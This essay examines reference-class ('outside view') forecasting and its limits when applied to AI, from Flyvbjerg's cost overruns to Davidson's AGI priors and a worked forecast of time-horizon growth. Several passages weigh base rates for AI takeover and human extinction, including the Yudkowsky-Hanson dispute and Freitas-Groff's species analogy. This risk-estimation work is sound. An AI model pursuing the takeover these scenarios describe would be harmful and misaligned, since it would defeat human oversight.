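The forecasters who underestimated MATH scores in 2021 had past cases to learn from, but they relied on ones where progress was slow. There is good evidence that people forecast better when they start from the record of similar cases. Most of that evidence comes from tasks where people largely agree on which cases are similar, so it is less useful for forecasting a new technology.

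### Evidence for the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) proposes a five-step correction for experts' guesses. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates how widely its outcomes vary, makes an intuitive guess about the new case, judges how well such guesses usually predict, and then moves the guess towards the class average. In their example, an editor likes a manuscript more than 19 out of 20 others and therefore expects it to sell better than 19 out of 20. If the editor's past impressions had no connection with sales, the best forecast would be the average for such books.

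Kahneman and Tversky had not evaluated this procedure systematically. They also thought that some forecasts, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, had to rely on the details of the case because hardly any relevant record existed. The date of human-level AI looks like another example. But they suggested that changing the quantity being compared can make such a problem easier. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated products went over budget are easier to compare than their development costs. Similarly, no older technology had a time horizon, but we can compare how much of its earlier pace each technology's trend kept.

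In the interview on Conversable Economist, Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford as the expert on choosing reference classes. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg's method raises the planners' estimate by a percentage taken from the record of similar projects. Planners of a tram line in Edinburgh had a base estimate of £255 million and had added £64 million for contingencies. Half of the comparable rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. Adding these percentages to the base estimate gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

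These results are strong evidence that planners are too optimistic, but they concern errors in plans, and nobody has a comparable plan for what AI will be able to do. It is also harder to choose a reference class for a new kind of project. In Flyvbjerg's later data, the average overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations and 1% for solar farms, so the forecast for an unfamiliar kind of power station depends on which of the two it resembles.

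Experiments on conflicts come closer to testing analogies themselves. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others used structured analogies, a method the two researchers later used to audit environmental alarms. These experts thought of similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to the possible decisions. An administrator then turned their notes into forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. Forecasts were right 60% of the time for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though these experts may simply have known more about such disputes.

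Role-playing a conflict worked at least as well as listing analogies. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that role-playing reduced errors by 47%, compared with 39% for experts who could think of two or more analogies. The experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, which nobody has for a new technology.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested forecasting techniques in a four-year series of tournaments for American intelligence agencies. It gave some participants less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparison classes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11%. Because the training covered several techniques, the experiment doesn't show how much the comparison classes contributed. The questions concerned politics and economics,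 and most closed within a year. The project also identified the first superforecasters, and superforecasters later underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

### The reference class problem

In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn pointed out that every person or event has countless properties, and so belongs to countless classes. Hans Reichenbach recommended in 1949 that forecasters use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, give an exact statement of why this can fail. Suppose a case e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and that the outcome F has a different frequency in each:

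P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂)

The data show how often an outcome happens within each reference class, but not its probability in an individual case, so they don't determine which class's frequency to use.

In their main example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only ten pay. Nine of the ten boy scouts there pay, as do two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if the reference class is everyone at the rodeo, 33% if it is the Canadians and 10% if it is the scouts. Reichenbach's rule favours the class of Canadian scouts, which contains only Alfred.

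The answer follows from these numbers. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the three classes would conflict. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that a forecaster with good figures for two classes, but none for their overlap, can often still reach a reasonable conclusion.

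More data doesn't solve the problem in general. Records from a hundred more rodeos would make each percentage more precise, which would make it more certain that they differ. The records would also allow narrower classes, but each narrowing is another choice, and the narrowest class contains only Alfred. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for a book, which can be compared with all hardback novels, a large but varied class, or with the author's own books, a closer but smaller one. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who treat probability as a degree of belief face a version of the problem, as do those who define it as a frequency.

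The choice of reference class also depends on what the forecaster thinks drives the outcome. *Multitudinous outside views*, a post by a superforecaster, illustrates this with the question of when Kim Jong-un will die. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. But the most important fact may be that Kim is the dictator of a small nuclear power who saw what happened to Libya's Gaddafi after Gaddafi gave up his weapons programme, and that class has no other members. The post recommends consulting several models. A reader adds that a plain average of them can be worse than a weighted one, because some classes are barely relevant and others nearly duplicate each other.

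Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose one model predicts that 20% of a group of 5,000 hospital patients will be readmitted, and another predicts 40%. If 38% return, the first model is wrong about that group and the hospital can correct it. Forecasts of AI benchmark results can be corrected in a similar way, because there are many benchmarks and the results come quickly. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so a forecast of when it arrives can't be corrected like this.

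### The argument over AI

A dispute about AI on a mailing list in October 2005 started from the textbook committee. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that the committee's reference class worked because it was obvious. A curriculum expert could say what had happened to other teams doing almost the same thing. Nothing similar existed for AI, and Yudkowsky thought anyone who picked a class after hearing the question would pick one that gave the answer they wanted.

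The economist Robin Hanson suggested taking all the events that somebody predicted and described as unlike anything before, and counting how many happened. Yudkowsky asked why not use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that comparisons can be useful even when the cases aren't nearly identical, and that inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

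Hanson's own reference class for AI is the set of past jumps in growth, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these figures he extrapolated that the economy might next double every one to two weeks. But the past jumps in growth rate range from about 57-fold to 270-fold, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives a doubling time of three to 14 weeks. In comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that this outside view gives low odds that one small group will use AI to take over the world, because the gains from farming and industry spread.

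In 2010 Yudkowsky answered with *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He described students who expect to finish their homework ten days early and always finish one day early. Anyone can predict when they will finish their next essay, because each essay is like another ball drawn from the same barrel. Hanson's growth eras are not that alike, and other people used other classes. One blogger had put the belief in a coming technological singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is about to arrive, which had supposedly been right 0% of the time. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the start of human design. Hanson's class predicts a worldwide economic acceleration, the blogger's predicts no change, and Yudkowsky's predicts a sudden local takeover. Yudkowsky called arguing over these classes "reference class tennis".

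Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that people should compare how reliable their abstractions have been. Another reader pointed out that the evidence for outside views extends beyond homework, since Tetlock had found that simple models beat political experts.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a class of four growth eras that Hanson assembled to answer the question. *The Outside View isn't magic* adds that each transition between those eras already has a reasonable explanation, and that a common cause is unlikely. The objection is weaker against large collections such as technology costs, which researchers can examine without deciding case by case what counts. *inside outside view* similarly notes that two years of Christmas shopping resemble each other far more than the invention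 of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture.

*The Outside View isn't magic* also argues that reference class tennis ends once someone has a model that explains the data. Epidemiologists had such a model for COVID-19 and mpox, and it was more informative than WHO's list of emergencies. Nobody has an equally good model for AI, and the AI Futures Project's attempt soon needed revising.

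In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that forecasters stop using the term "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. People had begun to apply the term to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and even the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. His lists of things people called outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of AI timelines. The experiments supported only the use of reference classes, but people gave the other methods the same credit.

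One reply was that speakers usually make their method clear, and that people who give up weak outside views may replace them with worse inside views. Yudkowsky expected people to keep making the same loose comparisons and call them reference classes. He proposed treating a comparison as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from each other.

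### Does extinction risk have a class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. They accept that no forecast has a single correct class, and that AI extinction differs from other cases in degree. Car insurers can choose among classes of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20%. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

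Astronomers have never seen an extinction-level asteroid impact, but they can estimate the risk of one because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency. AI has no reference class or theory of that quality, so forecasts of extinction by AI rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave.

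Track records can't show whose forecasts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such probability estimates.

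This argument gives good reason not to treat any particular percentage as a measurement, but weaker reason to leave probabilities out of the decision. A government that rejects a precaution costing a hundredth of the loss it would avert is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it never states a probability. If the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, weak comparisons can still provide weak evidence.

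Freitas-Groff had collected such comparisons the year before in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He thinks even a long game of reference class tennis is informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and the results show which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. His classes include other threats to humanity, past inventions, faulty products, and species that met a more capable one. The species class gives the highest estimates of extinction in most versions. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, we can't use it to estimate whether anyone will build superhuman AI, but Freitas-Groff uses it mainly to estimate what would happen if someone did.

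The estimate from the species class also depends heavily on how the class is defined. About half of the largest animal species went extinct after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives an estimate of 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers all eight species of great ape. Only humans among them caused such extinctions, so the estimate falls to 6.25%. For all 450 or so primate species, it is 0.11%.

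### Averaging over research goals

Tom Davidson took a more systematic approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published in 2021 when he worked at Open Philanthropy. He asked when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does virtually any mental task as well as a person at no greater cost, and used only very general information. He treated each year of research as a trial that could succeed. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/m, then after n failures the chance in the next year is

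1 / (m + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case with m = 2. Davidson thought this unreasonable because it means that AI researchers had a 50% chance of achieving AGI in their first year. With 64 years of failure by 2020, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

To choose a better m, he looked at several classes of research goals. These included technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians had taken about 117 years to solve half of the conjectures, which is roughly 0.6% a year. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. The chance of success within the next k years is

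k / (m + n + k − 1)

For the 16 years to 2036, this gives 1.5%, 4.2% and 8.9% respectively.

Davidson then considered versions of the model in which a trial is a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power. These gave higher probabilities of AGI because both were growing quickly. He gave each version a weight and reduced the weight of those under which AGI was likely before 2020. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

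The method makes its choices explicit, and it keeps a forecaster from starting at 0.01% or 50% without a reason. But it leaves out everything people have learned about how close AGI is. With the central value, the version based on calendar years gives a 2.6% chance for the ten years after 2026, because it counts each year without AGI as another failure, whatever progress was made. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to adjust.

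### Two ways of averaging

Davidson's weighted average pools several probabilities, meaning it combines them into one. One common pooling method takes the mean of the probabilities. Another takes the geometric mean of the odds (the nth root of the product of n odds) and converts it back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the first method gives 25.5%. The second gives about 9%, because the odds are 1/99 and 1, and their geometric mean is about 0.1.

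If one of two models is right and each is equally likely to be the right one, the mean of their probabilities is the correct answer. The geometric mean of odds is more suitable when several forecasters are interpreting much the same evidence and each makes errors. It also gives the same result whether the forecasts are adjusted before or after pooling. Suppose new evidence triples the odds. Forecasts of 1% and 50% become 2.9% and 75%, and their mean is 39%, whereas taking the mean first gives 25.5%, which becomes 51%. The geometric mean of odds gives 23% either way. A forecaster who uses the mean should pool first, because new evidence also changes how much each model deserves to be trusted.

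The choice of averaging method matters most when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Freitas-Groff used the species reference class to estimate what share of humanity's resources superhuman AI would control after 50 years. His estimates ranged from less than one part in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted mean was 6%, more than 400 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.014%.

A single tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean. If one estimate has odds of 1 and another has odds of 1 in ten billion, their geometric mean is 1 in 100,000. An estimate of zero would make the mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next smallest value, which makes the result depend on that value. These estimates are also shares of resources. If each describes a possible future, the expected share is the ordinary mean, not the geometric mean.

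For extinction within 50 years, the species class gives a probability of 6.7% using the arithmetic mean and 0.5% using the geometric mean. Across all the classes, the two methods give about 4% and 0.03%. A forecast that reports only one of these figures therefore depends mostly on the choice of averaging method.

### Five tests for a class

The cases discussed so far suggest several requirements for a reference class. The forecaster should fix the rule for selecting cases before seeing how they turned out, which Green and Armstrong couldn't do because they asked for alarms whose outcomes were known. The class should include both successes and failures, unlike Mueller's list of failed prophecies. The cases should involve the same quantity as the forecast, since internet companies' capacity was a poor guide to their traffic. They should also share a mechanism, because a difference in mechanism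 separated mpox from COVID-19.

Finally, the class needs enough independent cases. If half the cases had some outcome, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 96 cases and 33 points with nine. This requirement often conflicts with the two before it, because a closer match usually leaves fewer cases.

The first table applies the tests to classes that people use to judge whether AI will keep its pace. "Partly" means the class meets the requirement for some cases or in a weaker form.

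| Class | Rule fixed first | All outcomes included | Same quantity | Shared mechanism | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in early 2020 | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Farmer and Lafond's technology costs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 53 |
| M3 business and economic series | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3,003 |
| Airspeed, population, solar power and transistors | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | 4 |
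| Technologies on Gartner's charts | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Over 200 |
| Earlier AI booms | No | Partly | No | Partly | 2 to 4 |
| Run-ups in industries' share prices | Yes | Yes | No | No | 40 |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch's innovations | Yes | Yes | No | No | 58 |
| Announcements that AI had stalled | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Scored forecasts of AI benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dozens, mostly since 2021 |

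Share prices fail here only because the question is about AI's abilities. For a question about whether AI shares will crash, the 40 share-price run-ups would pass most of the tests. Lindy's law doesn't appear because it has no cases, only an assumption about how long things last. COVID-19 fails every test, but it can show that people are slow to notice fast growth.

The scored forecasts match best, but they are far from independent. Technology costs are the best large class, although Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that hadn't improved.

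The second table concerns whether an alarm about AI is likely to prove true.

| Class | Rule fixed first | All outcomes included | Same quantity | Shared mechanism | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's declared emergencies | Yes | Yes | No | No | 9 |
| Hansen and Tickner's disputed regulations | No | Partly | Partly | No | 88 |
| Green and Armstrong's environmental alarms | No | Partly | Partly | No | 26 |
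| Mueller's and Landau-Taylor's predictions of collapse | No | No | Yes | Partly | About a dozen |
| Tornado warnings | Yes | Yes | No | No | Thousands |
| Species that met a more capable one | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | 1 that caused mass extinctions |

None of these classes gives a usable base rate for AI catastrophe. The well-constructed ones concern storms and diseases, and the ones about technology or civilisation consist of cases that someone selected to make a point.

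### A worked forecast

A question about growth has better reference classes. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know whether the time horizon will keep at least half its present growth rate for two years. The present rate, a doubling every four months, would multiply it by 64, and half that rate would multiply it by eight. The forecaster can therefore ask whether the longest time horizon in December 2028 will be at least eight times the longest in December 2026. The forecaster would also have to decide in advance which newer test will count, because METR's older tasks are too easy. The calculation that follows illustrates the method and is too rough to rely on.

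Under Lindy's law, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + 1) chance of lasting at least one more. Counted from 2019, the trend in the horizon is about 7.6 years old, which gives 88%. Counted from the first reasoning models in September 2024, it is 2.2 years old, which gives 69%. Another 12 months at the present pace would raise the horizon eightfold, even if growth then stopped.

Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs provide two more. In their basic formula, the average improvement over two years typically differs from the long-run rate by about K/√2, where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The squared errors they observed were about twice as large as the formula predicts, so the typical miss is close to K. Solar modules improved by 10% a year with a K of 15%, so a shortfall of a third of K would halve the pace. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the two-year pace has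 a 63% chance of staying above half the long-run rate. For transistors, K was about half the yearly improvement, so the chance is 84%.

The M3 series would give a much lower estimate. If a monthly trend has a 90% chance of continuing each month, which corresponds to a damping parameter of 0.9, its chance of lasting a year is 0.9¹², or 28%. The forecaster leaves out this estimate because business series measure something different and have different causes.

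| Estimate | Chance of at least an eightfold rise | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from 2019 | 88% | 7.6 |
| Lindy's law, from September 2024 | 69% | 2.2 |
| Costs as erratic as those of solar modules | 63% | 1.7 |
| Costs as steady as those of transistors | 84% | 5.3 |

The mean of the four probabilities is 76%. The geometric mean of the odds is 3.5, or 78%.

The forecaster then adjusts for evidence about AI itself. METR's estimate that AI has helped to double the speed of progress at Anthropic suggests that the pace will hold. If such evidence is twice as likely when the pace will hold as when it won't, it doubles the odds. Falling share prices and voters' support for limits on data centres are perhaps weak evidence against this. If computing power provides half of the growth in time horizons and stops growing altogether, the doubling time becomes eight months, exactly the threshold.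 If this evidence multiplies the odds by three-quarters, the two adjustments together raise the odds from 3.5 to 5.3, which gives a forecast of 84%.

Both multipliers are guesses, so it is worth seeing how much they matter. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others.

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Use the mean of probabilities instead of odds | 83% |
| Require the trend to last two full years under Lindy's law | 79% |
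| Add the M3 business series to the pool | 77% |
| Make no adjustment for knowledge about AI | 78% |
| Let that knowledge halve the odds instead | 64% |
| Use only Lindy's law, from 2019 | 92% |
| Use only costs as steady as those of transistors | 89% |
| Use only Lindy's law, from September 2024 | 77% |
| Use only costs as erratic as those of solar modules | 72% |
| Use only the M3 business series | 37% |

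The choice of class affects the estimate most, moving it from 37% to 92%. The choice of pooling method changes it by only one percentage point because the four estimates are close together, whereas it changed Freitas-Groff's result more than 400-fold. A forecaster with limited time would do better to look for another class of measured technology trends than to refine the average.
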